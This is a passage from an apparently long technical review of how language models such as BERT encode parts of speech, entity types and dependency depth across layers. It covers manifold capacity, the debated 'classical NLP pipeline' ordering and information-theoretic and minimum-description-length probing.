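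On these words, capacity for parts of speech rises across the layers while radius, dimension and centre correlation fall. The effect is strongest in the middle layers. Mamou and colleagues suggest that it weakens towards the top because the last layer has to predict the word, which brings the vectors for its different uses closer together again.

In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, all tokens of "closed" form a tight group at layer 0 whatever their tag, because only their positions distinguish them. In higher layers, the group spreads out, and the verbs and adjectives within it move apart.

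The rising curve for ambiguous words and the falling curve for ordinary ones are not strictly comparable. The 25 ambiguous words cover only 13 of the 33 tags, and each curve is scaled to its own starting point, which is probably much lower for words chosen because their tags can't be distinguished at layer 0. The difference in direction is still good evidence that context adds information about parts of speech, since a list of words and their usual tags would not produce that difference.

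Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked at similar words in newer left-to-right models. They took 78 English words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and averaged each word's vectors separately for the two uses. They then split each average into four parts:

average for a word in a class = overall average + word part + class part + remainder

The word part is what "walk" has in common across both uses. The class part is what all the verbs, or all the nouns, have in common. The remainder is specific to "walk" as a verb. In the last layer of six models, and leaving aside variation between contexts, the parts accounted for these shares of the differences between averages:

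| Part | Share |
|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% |
| Class | 4–8% |
| Remainder | 10–25% |

The remainder is almost absent at layer 0 and, like the class part, grows with depth. After Houghton and colleagues removed both the word part and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, a linear probe could still tell a single word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% accuracy in one large model and 94% in another, compared with 50% by chance.

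This may explain why tags can separate within each word while the overall classes remain hard to separate. If "walk" and "face" each have noun and verb uses that differ in partly different directions, the vectors for all verbs stay spread out. The remainder may not be purely grammatical, though, because "face" also means something different as a verb. Some of it may come from the architecture, since small nonlinear networks developed a slight remainder even in an artificial language that had none.

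### Open and closed word classes

Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, have a small, fixed membership, while open classes, such as nouns and verbs, can gain new words. In BERT, closed classes are well separated at layer 0, but their contribution to capacity falls sharply in later layers as their radius and dimension grow. Open classes start out tangled and change little across layers.

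Capacity also declined less in classes with more distinct words, for both parts of speech and semantic tags. A closed class behaves much like a single word, and the Penn tag for "to" contains only that word. About half of the 33 tags are closed, so the overall decline for parts of speech is partly due to counting every tag equally.

Closed-class vectors may spread out because they take up information from the words around them. "The" has little content of its own, so most of what a higher layer adds has to come from the sentence. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, found evidence of this in ModernBERT and BigBird, two more recent models that use context from both sides. For 928 medical abstracts, they trained a classifier to predict the specialty, such as oncology or neurology, from the average vector of each abstract's determiners, pronouns and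 prepositions. In early layers, this was much less accurate than using nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Around layer 19 of both models, accuracy rose steeply to nearly the same level.

Vallisa and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the vectors fill around each token. The method counts a token's neighbours within a certain distance and again within a smaller one. If halving the distance leaves one eighth of the neighbours, the local dimension is 3, because 1/8 = (1/2)³. The local dimension differs from the D in manifold capacity, which depends on the points that matter for separating classes. In the two models above and in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the local dimension tended to rise and fall earlier around closed-class words than around open-class words. The differences between parts of speech narrowed in the last layers.

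A classifier could guess a token's word class from its local dimension at every layer and how much its nearest neighbours had changed, using measurements from all four models. It distinguished closed-class from open-class words with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when the features were shuffled. When it had to choose the exact part of speech out of seven, its accuracy was 52.9%, while the shuffled features gave 17.1%.

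Vallisa and colleagues' conclusion that the geometry encodes grammatical role independently of the word itself is too strong, because the classifier could be relying on word frequency. "The" occurs dozens of times in a long document, so in the lower layers its tokens have many close neighbours of the same word, while those of a rare noun do not. Comparing open-class and closed-class words that occur equally often in the same document would separate frequency from grammar.

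*Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026) grouped tokens in BERT and GPT-2 by more properties, including length, distance from the head and number of dependents. The vectors of open-class words, longer tokens and predicates with several dependents filled more dimensions than those of short function words and modifiers that precede their heads. This agrees with the 2020 description of open classes as large and tangled, and suggests that the position of words in the dependency tree also affects the shape of the cloud their vectors form.

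### Why probe accuracy can rise while capacity falls

Probes on visible words generally tag parts of speech more accurately above layer 0 than at layer 0, which seems to contradict the fall in capacity. To investigate, Mamou and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each tag to separate its tokens from all others. They then counted how many of the tag's test tokens it classified correctly.

Accuracy rose across the layers with 80% of the tokens for training and 20% for testing, the split that Liu and colleagues had used, but fell with 10% for training and 90% for testing. On hidden words, accuracy rose with either split.

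The reason is probably that the lower layers are easier to learn from and the higher ones contain more to learn. At layer 0, all tokens of "the" lie close together, so one or two examples are enough to locate the rest. In higher layers they are more spread out, so a few examples are less useful for locating the others. But the higher layers also distinguish the verb "closed" from the adjective, and a classifier can learn that difference if it has enough examples. At layer 0 it couldn't do so with any amount of training data.

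If Mamou and colleagues used the same 50 tokens per tag as for capacity, the smaller training set had only 5 tokens per tag and the larger had 40. This would also explain why their result seems to differ from Zhang and Bowman's, in which a trained network kept most of its accuracy when they cut the labelled sentences to 1%. Those 400 sentences still contained several thousand tokens, so Zhang and Bowman did not test with labelled data this scarce.

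Mamou and colleagues draw a similar distinction from their plots. Across all words, the classes become more tangled, which lowers capacity, while the tags within each word become more separated, which helps a probe. Lower capacity also need not hurt a probe that still has enough dimensions. The figures above imply that the 33 tags need about 223 dimensions at the bottom of BERT and 365 at the top, and the probe has 768 at both.

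More recent results on parts of speech vary less across layers. Bondielli and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 17 universal tags on sparse-autoencoder features from every layer of Llama 3 8B. Scores were roughly stable, with a slight dip for all tags in the last few layers. The number of features in their compact set also changed little, from 530 at layer 2 to 498 at layer 30, although individual tags relied on different features at different layers.

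Capacity and probe accuracy also diverge in current reasoning models. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning work through nested true-or-false expressions step by step, and grouped its vectors by whether the answer to a given step was true or false. Capacity for these two classes rose just before the model wrote the answer, then dropped almost to the baseline. But a linear probe could still read the answer with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two steps.

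Chun and colleagues propose that probe accuracy measures whether information is retained, and capacity measures whether it is ready for use. Their view is supported by the fact that capacity rose again when a later step depended on the answer, even if the prompt stopped the model from writing it out. But a fall in capacity doesn't by itself show that the model can no longer use the information, because capacity drops whenever the difference between two classes becomes small relative to other variation in the vectors. A later layer could still extract that difference along a single direction, as the probe does.

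### Training BERT on parts of speech

Mamou and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech and measured capacity and tagging performance after different numbers of updates. The last column shows the number of dimensions needed for 33 tags, calculated from the capacity.

| Updates | Capacity | F1 | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0903 | 0.04 | 365 |
| 5 | 0.0915 | 0.11 | 361 |
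| 10 | 0.0998 | 0.34 | 331 |
| 20 | 0.1362 | 0.55 | 242 |
| 50 | 0.2361 | 0.87 | 140 |

By the end, capacity for parts of speech on visible words rose from layer to layer, whereas before it had fallen. The model can therefore arrange its vectors so that the tags are easy to separate, but predicting masked words does not require it to do so at positions where the word is visible.

Capacity and F1 have a correlation of 0.93, and Mamou and colleagues conclude that capacity can capture task performance. The correlation is weak support for this because it is based on five points from a single training run, and any two quantities that grow during training will correlate.

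The F1 of 0.04 is also a misleading measure of what the vectors contain. Fine-tuning adds a new classifier on top of BERT, and after one update that classifier has learned almost nothing. BERT's vectors have barely changed by then, and a fully trained linear probe on the vectors of ordinary BERT gets about 97% of tags right. A capacity near 0.09 can therefore accompany either very poor or very good tagging. A better test would train a new probe to completion at each stage and compare its accuracy with capacity.

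Fine-tuning on parts of speech also raised capacity for the other labels on visible words, which suggests that the labels share some structure. On hidden words, it had little effect on parts of speech and made words and entity types slightly harder to separate. The weak effect on hidden words is unsurprising, because the mask symbol never appeared during fine-tuning.

### Dependency depth does not fit the measure

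The depth results are the least reliable of the five. The corpus contains only 12 tokens each at depths 18 and 19, 5 at depth 20 and 4 at depth 21. Small classes are easier to separate, and they raise the lower bound for depth from 0.040 to about 0.047. Resampling doesn't help, because all five repetitions use the same few tokens. A word at depth 21 also depends on a word at depth 20 in the same sentence, which depends on one at depth 19. The deepest classes probably come from a handful of very long sentences, so their vectors may be similar for reasons unrelated to depth.

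A more serious problem is that capacity doesn't depend on the order of the depths. A model could encode depth perfectly by placing all words along one line, with the root at one end and the deepest words at the other. A single cut could then separate shallow words from deep ones, but not even depths from odd ones. Of the roughly 4.2 million ways to divide 22 depths into two groups, a cut on this line can produce only 44. Such a model could score perfectly on a depth probe and still have a very low capacity, unless other differences between the classes raised it. The decline on hidden words is therefore not evidence that BERT fails to encode their depth.

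Mamou and colleagues recognised this and suggested regression as a better approach. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, have since extended the theory to numerical labels. Instead of random groupings, their version requires a single list of weights **w** that recovers the number y for every vector **x** in a class, to within a tolerance ε:

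|**w** · **x** − y| ≤ ε

The capacity is the largest number of classes per dimension for which such weights still exist. For dependency depth, with a tolerance just under half a link, rounding would give the correct depth for every token. Slatton and colleagues tested the method on recordings from the macaque visual system, where the position and size of objects became easier to read at later stages of processing. They did not apply it to language models.

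Using it for depth would also test a different kind of encoding from the one tested by Hewitt and Manning's probe, which squares its numbers before adding them. In the idealised arrangement of the chef sentence, where "store" has the coordinates (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), both methods give "store" a depth of 4. If some of the same directions had the opposite sign in another sentence, so that a word at depth 4 had the coordinates (1, −1, 1, −1, 0), the squares would still add up to 4, but the plain sum would be 0.

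## Whether the labels follow the order of the layers

The published scores support only part of the pipeline hypothesis, which many researchers accepted after 2019. It holds that BERT's layers follow the order of steps in older language software, with parts of speech easiest to read from the lower layers, sentence structure from layers further up, and meaning from the highest.

### Where each label peaks

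The table shows how the linear-probe scores of Liu and colleagues change across the layers of the smaller BERT.

| Label | GloVe | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.49 | 89.99 | 96.95 (layer 6) | 96.09 |
| Semantic tag | 80.92 | 82.25 | 93.72 (layer 6) | 92.34 |
| Entity type | 53.22 | 53.50 | 82.71 (layer 9) | 80.64 |

Entity types peak three layers above parts of speech, as the hypothesis predicts. Semantic tags don't fit the hypothesis, because they peak at the same layer as parts of speech and improve slightly faster. By layer 2, the semantic-tag probe has made 87% of its total improvement over layer 0, compared with 83% for parts of speech and 60% for entity types. In the translation encoders of 2018, by contrast, extra layers helped semantic tags slightly more than parts of speech.

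Labels for sentence structure peak at layers 7 and 8. Liu and colleagues had the probe name the phrases above a word in the parse tree. It worked best at layer 7 for the phrase directly above the word, and at layer 8 for the phrases one and two levels further up. Hewitt and Manning reported their depth results for the smaller BERT at layer 7. Semantic tags therefore become readable slightly before the parse, whereas the old software needed the parse first.

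This looks more like a ranking by how much of the sentence a label depends on. Entity types don't fit that ranking well either, because the name itself is usually the best clue to its type. They may peak late because the probe also has to find where each name begins and ends.

The peaks are also spread over several layers. On parts of speech, every layer from 4 to 10 scores within half a point of the best, as do layers 4 to 8 on semantic tags and layers 8 to 11 on entity types. Layers 6 and 7 differ by only 0.03 points on parts of speech, or 3 tokens in 10,000, and on a second treebank the peak moves from layer 6 to layer 8. There is stronger evidence that entity types peak later, because their score at layer 6 is still 1.9 points below their best.

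The lag also appears in the larger BERT and in OpenAI's first GPT, an early generative model:

| Model | Layers | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Entity type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT | 12 | 4 and 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Smaller BERT | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Larger BERT | 24 | 13 and 14 | 13 | 17 |

GPT's entity scores hardly change from layer 7 upwards, so their peak at layer 12 means little. But in all three models, the scores for parts of speech and semantic tags peak together, and those for entity types peak later.

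Scores then fall towards the top of BERT, most steeply in the larger model, where the score for entity types drops from 84.44 at layer 17 to 74.83 at layer 24. Liu and colleagues suspected that the upper layers specialise in the training task and lose other information as a result. They tested this on three versions of ELMo by training new classifiers to predict the neighbouring words from each layer. In the LSTM versions, higher layers generally predicted words better and did worse on the linguistic probes. In the transformer version, the top layer predicted words best, but the layers below it showed no steady trend.

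They concluded that information about meaning probably reaches the higher layers because it happens to help predict words, not because those layers are there to process meaning. That seems plausible for BERT too, although they did not run the test on it.

### Averaging over the layers

The study that gave the pipeline hypothesis much of its influence did not look at peaks. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used edge probing, in which the probe labels a marked stretch of text, or a pair of stretches for relations such as the link between a verb and its subject. Information about a label may lie in several layers, so they gave the probe a mixture of all of them:

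mixed vector = γ (s₀**h**₀ + s₁**h**₁ + … + s_L**h**_L)

Here **h**₀ to **h**_L are the word's vectors at each layer. The weights s₀ to s_L are positive and sum to 1, and γ scales the result. Training adjusts the weights together with the probe, so a large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + … + L·s_L

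The centre of gravity is 6 both when all the weight is on layer 6 and when half is on layer 0 and half on layer 12.

Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes with access to more and more layers, starting with layer 0 alone, then layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score when layer ℓ joins the mixture. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

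expected layer = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

Liu and colleagues' scores give a rough estimate of the expected layer if the best score from any single layer up to ℓ is used in place of the score of a probe that combines those layers. For the smaller BERT, the expected layer is about 1.8 for parts of speech, 1.7 for semantic tags and 2.7 for entity types, far below the peaks at layers 6, 6 and 9. Most of the improvement comes in the first two layers, and the small gains after that barely change the average. The expected layer therefore describes where a label becomes readable for most examples, while the peak depends on the last few difficult ones.

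Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came lowest in the layers, followed by parsing, entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. They did not test semantic tags or dependency depth.

The order held on average but not in every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", Toronto is a sports team. A probe for semantic roles labelled it as the one affected by the action at layer 2 or 3, but the entity probe's label changed from place to organisation only between layers 3 and 7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed to organisation in layers 4 and 5.

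Tenney and colleagues suggest that BERT can revise low-level decisions using high-level information. The timing in the Toronto example is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the semantic role caused the change in entity type. The role and the entity type could both depend on the same clue, such as the word "playoffs".

### Late or merely spread out?

A label's expected layer is an average, so it can be high for two different reasons. In the larger BERT, it is about 12.5 if all the label's gains come at layers 12 and 13. If the label instead gains equally from all 24 layers, half of its gains come in the lower half of the model, but its expected layer is still (1 + 2 + … + 24)/24 = 12.5.

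Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argue in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that this explains much of the reported order. Across the eight tasks in the 2019 study, they found a correlation of 0.933 between expected layer and position in the pipeline. But tasks later in the pipeline also had more evenly spread gains, with a correlation of −0.869 between position and how concentrated the gains were. The centre of gravity, which was supposed to measure the same order, had a correlation of only 0.319 with pipeline position, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

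For every task, the largest gain came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came at layer 1. Niu and colleagues also ranked the layers by gain and measured how closely the ranking followed depth, on a scale where 1 means that each layer adds less than the one below it and a negative value means that later layers tend to add more. They found 0.659 for parts of speech, 0.493 for dependencies and 0.377 for entity types. The lowest value, 0.261 for classifying relations between entities, is still positive, so later layers did not tend to add more for any task.

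These values correlate with pipeline position at −0.793, which is unlikely to be chance. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive because concentration fits slightly better, at −0.869, but eight tasks are too few to choose between the two correlations. Their criticism weakens the interpretation of the order more than the order itself. Parts of speech depend on the lowest layers more than the other labels do, but the other labels are also encoded below the upper layers.

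Another weakness of the formula is that it gives a layer a negative weight when adding that layer lowers the score, and the result is then no longer a true average. Such drops sometimes occurred, and Tenney and colleagues attributed them to distracting features that cause the probe to overfit.

Niu and colleagues also re-examined *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (2019), in which Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reported that BERT encodes surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The probes in that study label whole sentences. Surface tasks such as predicting sentence length peaked early, at layers 3 and 4. But all three syntactic tasks and four of the five tasks that the study classed as semantic peaked between layers 6 and 9. On one of the semantic tasks, identifying the tense of the main verb, scores at layers 6 and 11 differed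 by only 0.3 points. Tense is also arguably a grammatical property rather than a semantic one.

Niu and colleagues tested how stable such results are by building a probe that learns a separate set of layer weights for each sentence and training it from 20 random starting points. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. On a task of spotting swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 from one starting point and 0.78 from another. A one-layer difference between two labels is therefore weak evidence unless it persists across repeated runs.

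For most tasks, their probe relied on the same word at every layer, but for the depth of a sentence's whole tree it relied on different words at different layers. The average best layer for tree depth was 3.2 for prepositions and 7.3 for nouns. Dependency depth as a label for single words might show a similar pattern, in which case one best layer for depth would average over word classes with quite different best layers.

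### Easy examples lower the average

Some examples of a label are much easier than others. BERT needs only the next word to link "the" to "market" in "the market", while a subject may be ten words away from its verb. A dataset with many short links will give dependencies a lower expected layer than one with many long links, even for the same task and model.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, measured this effect in the smaller BERT. They grouped examples by context length, the distance from the first to the last word that a label covers. For entity types this is the length of the name, and for dependencies it is the distance between the two linked words. The expected layer for dependencies rose as they included longer examples.

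At equal context lengths, entity types always had a higher expected layer than dependencies. But the order reversed when Slobodkin and colleagues compared medium-length names with long dependencies. The invented numbers below show how this can happen, assuming for simplicity that every example counts equally.

| Label | Layer, short examples | Layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Average layer |
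|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity type | 4 | 6 | 10% | 4.2 |
| Dependency | 3 | 5 | 90% | 4.8 |

Entity types come later for short examples and for long ones, but dependencies come later on average because most of them are long.

Slobodkin and colleagues could produce many different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mixture of lengths, but their 196 rankings are only about 4% of the 5,040 possible. Some of the order must therefore come from the tasks themselves or from other differences between the datasets. Controlling for length supports the order that Tenney and colleagues reported for entity types and dependencies.

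Context length is only a rough measure of difficulty, because the type of a one-word name can depend on a distant word. Parts of speech were not among the seven tasks. Their labels always cover a single word, so this method can't separate easy words from those whose label depends on neighbouring words.

The layer where a probe predicts a label most accurately also depends on how much the identity of the word helps the prediction, which favours the lower layers, and on how many labelled tokens the probe is trained on.

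### When the order appears during training

If BERT needed parts of speech to parse, one might expect it to learn them first. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) tracked nine tasks during the training of BERT models from five random starting points. They trained linear probes on a learned mixture of layers for each of 290 saved versions.

Scores rose most steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, out of 2 million. Scores for parts of speech passed 90% of their final value within the first 10,000 steps, and those for semantic tags rose similarly. Dependency scores levelled off only around 100,000 steps, and entity type scores were still improving after that. The late gains on entities came largely from people, organisations, products and events, whose names a model can only learn by encountering them. Among parts of speech, nouns kept improving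 the longest.

The model learns semantic tags at about the same point in training as parts of speech, and encodes them at a similar depth. Entity types appear later in training and in deeper layers. The names that improved last suggest that this is because there are so many names to learn. This explanation doesn't require the model to use parts of speech as a step towards entity types.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the pipeline emerges quite late in training. Early on, the centre of gravity for every task dropped into the lower half of the model, then climbed until about step 10,000. The tasks gradually separated by layer until about step 500,000. By then, syntactic tasks and the simpler semantic ones had converged on the middle layers, while judging sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another had moved higher.

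BERT's vectors already supported near-final accuracy on parts of speech when the tasks still largely shared layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that BERT needs the pipeline to work out grammar. Topic classification moved down to the lower layers, which also does not fit easily with a simple rule that meaning comes last. Individual words such as "goalkeeper" or "processor" often reveal a text's topic, so the probe needs little context to identify it.

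Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the centre of gravity, averaged over a whole dataset, differed little between random starting points. Niu and colleagues found instability when they looked at the best layer for each sentence. Both findings can be right if individual sentences vary a lot around a stable average.

### Removing vectors from early and late layers

Penn, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, has since revived the pipeline hypothesis on different evidence. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, look at how the length of vectors relates to their direction. For each token in a text, they calculate how closely its vector points in the same direction as every other vector at that layer, then test how well this predicts the vectors' lengths. They call the token a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way tend to be short, and an attracting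 magnet if they tend to be long. A magnet's strength is the share of the variation in length that direction accounts for, so despite the name it measures only correlation.

They applied the method to 100 paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models (Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B). In the early layers, function words such as "the" and "was" tended strongly to be repelling magnets, with correlations as high as 0.8 between magnet strength and word type. The pattern faded in deeper layers. The method uses no trained probe, so its results can't come from a probe that learned the labels itself.

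However, the pattern is weak evidence that early layers process grammar. Whether a word is a function word hardly depends on the sentence, and BERT's layer 0 already separates closed word classes well. Function words are also very frequent, which could affect their vectors in ways unrelated to grammar.

A second experiment tests whether the magnets matter. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn fine-tuned one BERT to tag parts of speech and another to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then replaced strongly repelling magnets in early layers and strongly attracting magnets in late layers with vectors of zeros. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

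| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.98 | 6.79 | 77.92 | 61.11 |
| 2 | 78.52 | 11.32 | 83.75 | 80.83 |
| 3 | 85.77 | 42.74 | 89.58 | 81.81 |
| 10 | 94.90 | 94.90 | 91.67 | 85.14 |
| 11 | 94.90 | 94.90 | 90.97 | 76.25 |
| 12 | 92.91 | 90.15 | 90.42 | 69.58 |

Removing early magnets ruins tagging, while removing late ones mainly hurts sentiment analysis. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn take this as support for the view that BERT encodes syntax in its early layers and semantics in its late ones.

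The contrast is clearest at layer 2, where tagging accuracy collapses and sentiment accuracy barely differs from the random comparison. It is less clear at layer 1 than it looks, because guessing between positive and negative is right about half the time. At 61%, the sentiment model has lost most of its ability too.

Tagging accuracy at layers 10 and 11 is exactly 94.90% whether magnets or random tokens are removed, and probably also 94.9% with nothing removed. (The paper gives 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment without any removal, but these figures look swapped.) This is odd, because replacing a word's vector with zeros just before the model tags that word should lower accuracy. Most likely, the tagging model had few or no strong attracting magnets at these layers, so there was almost nothing to remove. If so, the unchanged score doesn't show that late layers are unimportant for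 tagging.

Part-of-speech tagging and sentiment classification differ in more than whether they test syntax or semantics. Tagging requires a label for every word, including "the" and "was", while sentiment classification requires one label for the whole text and depends mostly on words like "stunning". Semantic tagging would be a fairer comparison with part-of-speech tagging, because it also labels every word. If removing early magnets damaged semantic tagging as badly as part-of-speech tagging, the relevant difference would be between labelling words and judging whole texts.

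### Newer generative models

Recent studies of generative models mostly follow one kind of label at a time, which makes it hard to compare the order of labels. These studies show little sign of an early peak for parts of speech. In Llama 3 8B, Bondielli and colleagues got a macro F1 of 0.77 at layer 2, 0.79 at layer 15 and 0.81 at layer 30 from compact sets of sparse-autoencoder features. The rise is small but continues to near the top of the model, whereas BERT's scores were already falling near its top.

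Further training can change how probe accuracy varies across layers. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained linear probes to identify nouns, verbs and adjectives at nine layers, from 0 to 32, before and after further training the models. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points or less at layers 0 and 4 and generally rose in later layers. It changed in much the same way in comparison models that received ordinary further training without extra information about word meanings. The layer at which a part of speech is easiest to identify therefore depends partly on when training stops, as the BERT checkpoints also suggest.

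Sentence structure has no single location among the layers either. Chen and Chin found that the contrast between "think he ate" and "see him eat" appeared across a broad range of layers, while the smaller contrast between "see him eat" and "expect him to eat" was more localised.

Entity types give the best hint that some order persists. The results of Morand and colleagues on name boundaries and of Popovič and Färber on types suggest that a name's boundaries may be encoded in earlier layers than its type. But the two studies used different probes, models and definitions of a name, and only a comparison on the same model and text could confirm the order.

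## What a high score shows about the model

Suppose a linear probe tags "closed" correctly in both "the market closed" and "the closed market". Researchers have drawn three conclusions from results like this:

- a classifier can predict the part of speech from BERT's vector;
- the vector makes the part of speech easy to predict;
- BERT uses the part of speech when it predicts words.

A high score directly supports only the claim that the label is predictable, which turns out to say very little about BERT.

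### No more information than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which a vector R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, without the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains with the vector. For the English parts of speech in their data, H(T) is 3.61 bits, which is like choosing among about 12 equally likely tags.

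BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone. By a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, a computation can lose information about T but can't add any:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that BERT never computes exactly the same vector for two different tokens. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so the inequality also holds in the other direction. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text does. The same argument applies to entity types and dependency depth.

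The assumption fails at layer 0 and, in left-to-right models, when two sentences differ only after the word. In these cases, the word's vector can lack information that the sentence contains.

Any probe q gives a lower bound on the mutual information, where H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss in bits:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A more accurate probe raises the lower bound on how much information the vectors carry about the labels, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend training the most accurate probe possible, however complex. They see no reason to penalise probes for memorising words, since people memorise words too. Their advice is right if the aim is to measure information. But by their own theorem, a perfect probe would measure only how much English sentences reveal about parts of speech, which depends on English and not on BERT.

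One study trained large probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared it with fastText, whose context-free vectors are built partly from spelling. BERT left less uncertainty about parts of speech than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's if they identify the word, so the probes must not have learned to extract all of it from the 38,000 training tokens. Even a powerful probe's results evidently depend on how easily it can extract the information.

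In English, BERT lowered the uncertainty that fastText had left from 0.39 bits to 0.23, a 41% reduction. Pimentel and colleagues instead express this gain as 4.4% of H(T), which makes context look unimportant.

They accept that BERT may make the information easier to extract, and call for a precise definition of ease. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers one, using the example of encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The proposed measure counts only what a chosen family of predictors V can use:

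I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Each H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach. Conditional probing uses linear probes as the family. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that vectors can contain more usable information than the text they were computed from without violating the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. The amount of usable information depends on the family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a label encoded in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

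### The cost of sending the labels

Ease can also mean that a probe needs only a few examples or a simple rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and ease in one number. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a text, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags. She wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible.

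Without a probe, each of the 45 tags costs log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, sending that tag costs only −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also cover the cost of conveying it. The online code does this without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure.
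2. Alice sends the tags for the first 0.1% of the tokens at the full price of 5.49 bits each.
3. Both train the probe on these tokens, which gives them identical probes.
4. Alice uses the probe to encode the next tags, up to 0.2% of the data.
5. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block. The later blocks end at 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.2%, 6.25%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%.

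The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | vectors in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of tokens in the first block, K is the number of labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The Penn Treebank training set has 950,028 tokens, so the first block costs about 5,200 bits. At full price the whole set would cost about 5.2 million. The code is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a small part of the data.

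The next table compares results for real tags with results for the random labels of a control task. Both sets of results come from ELMo vectors and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in kilobits of 1,024 bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real tags | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
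| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, because a word's random label never depends on context. The code for the random labels is still 1.7 times as long as the code for the real tags, since the probe has to learn the random labels word by word. At layer 1 the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the code for random labels is over five times as long.

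Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights and prunes units that take more bits to send than they save. For layer 1, the code lengths were 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random labels, similar to those from the online code. The pruned probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random labels.

Code length is also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random labels in 8 of 10 probe designs, while the real tags always had the shorter code. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers but didn't change their ranking by code length.

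The first contextual layer does better than the second on code length, worse on selectivity, and nearly the same on conditional probing. The results differ because code length measures how easily a probe learns the tags but not why. Random labels also have a shorter code at the first layer, so a short code can still be largely due to word identity.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. The probe was given the start and end of each name, so the entity scores measure only how well it identified each name's type.

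| Vectors | Parts of speech, accuracy | Parts of speech, code | Entity types, accuracy | Entity types, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 91.3 | 462 | 92.3 | 40 |
| Layer 1, random weights | 95.7 | 294 | 93.5 | 35 |
| Layer 1, trained | 97.8 | 192 | 95.0 | 27 |

Training shortens the code for both labels. But for parts of speech, the random network achieves 62% of the trained network's saving over layer 0, compared with about 38% for entity types. Parts of speech are easier to learn above layer 0 in large part simply because the vector includes some information about the neighbouring words.

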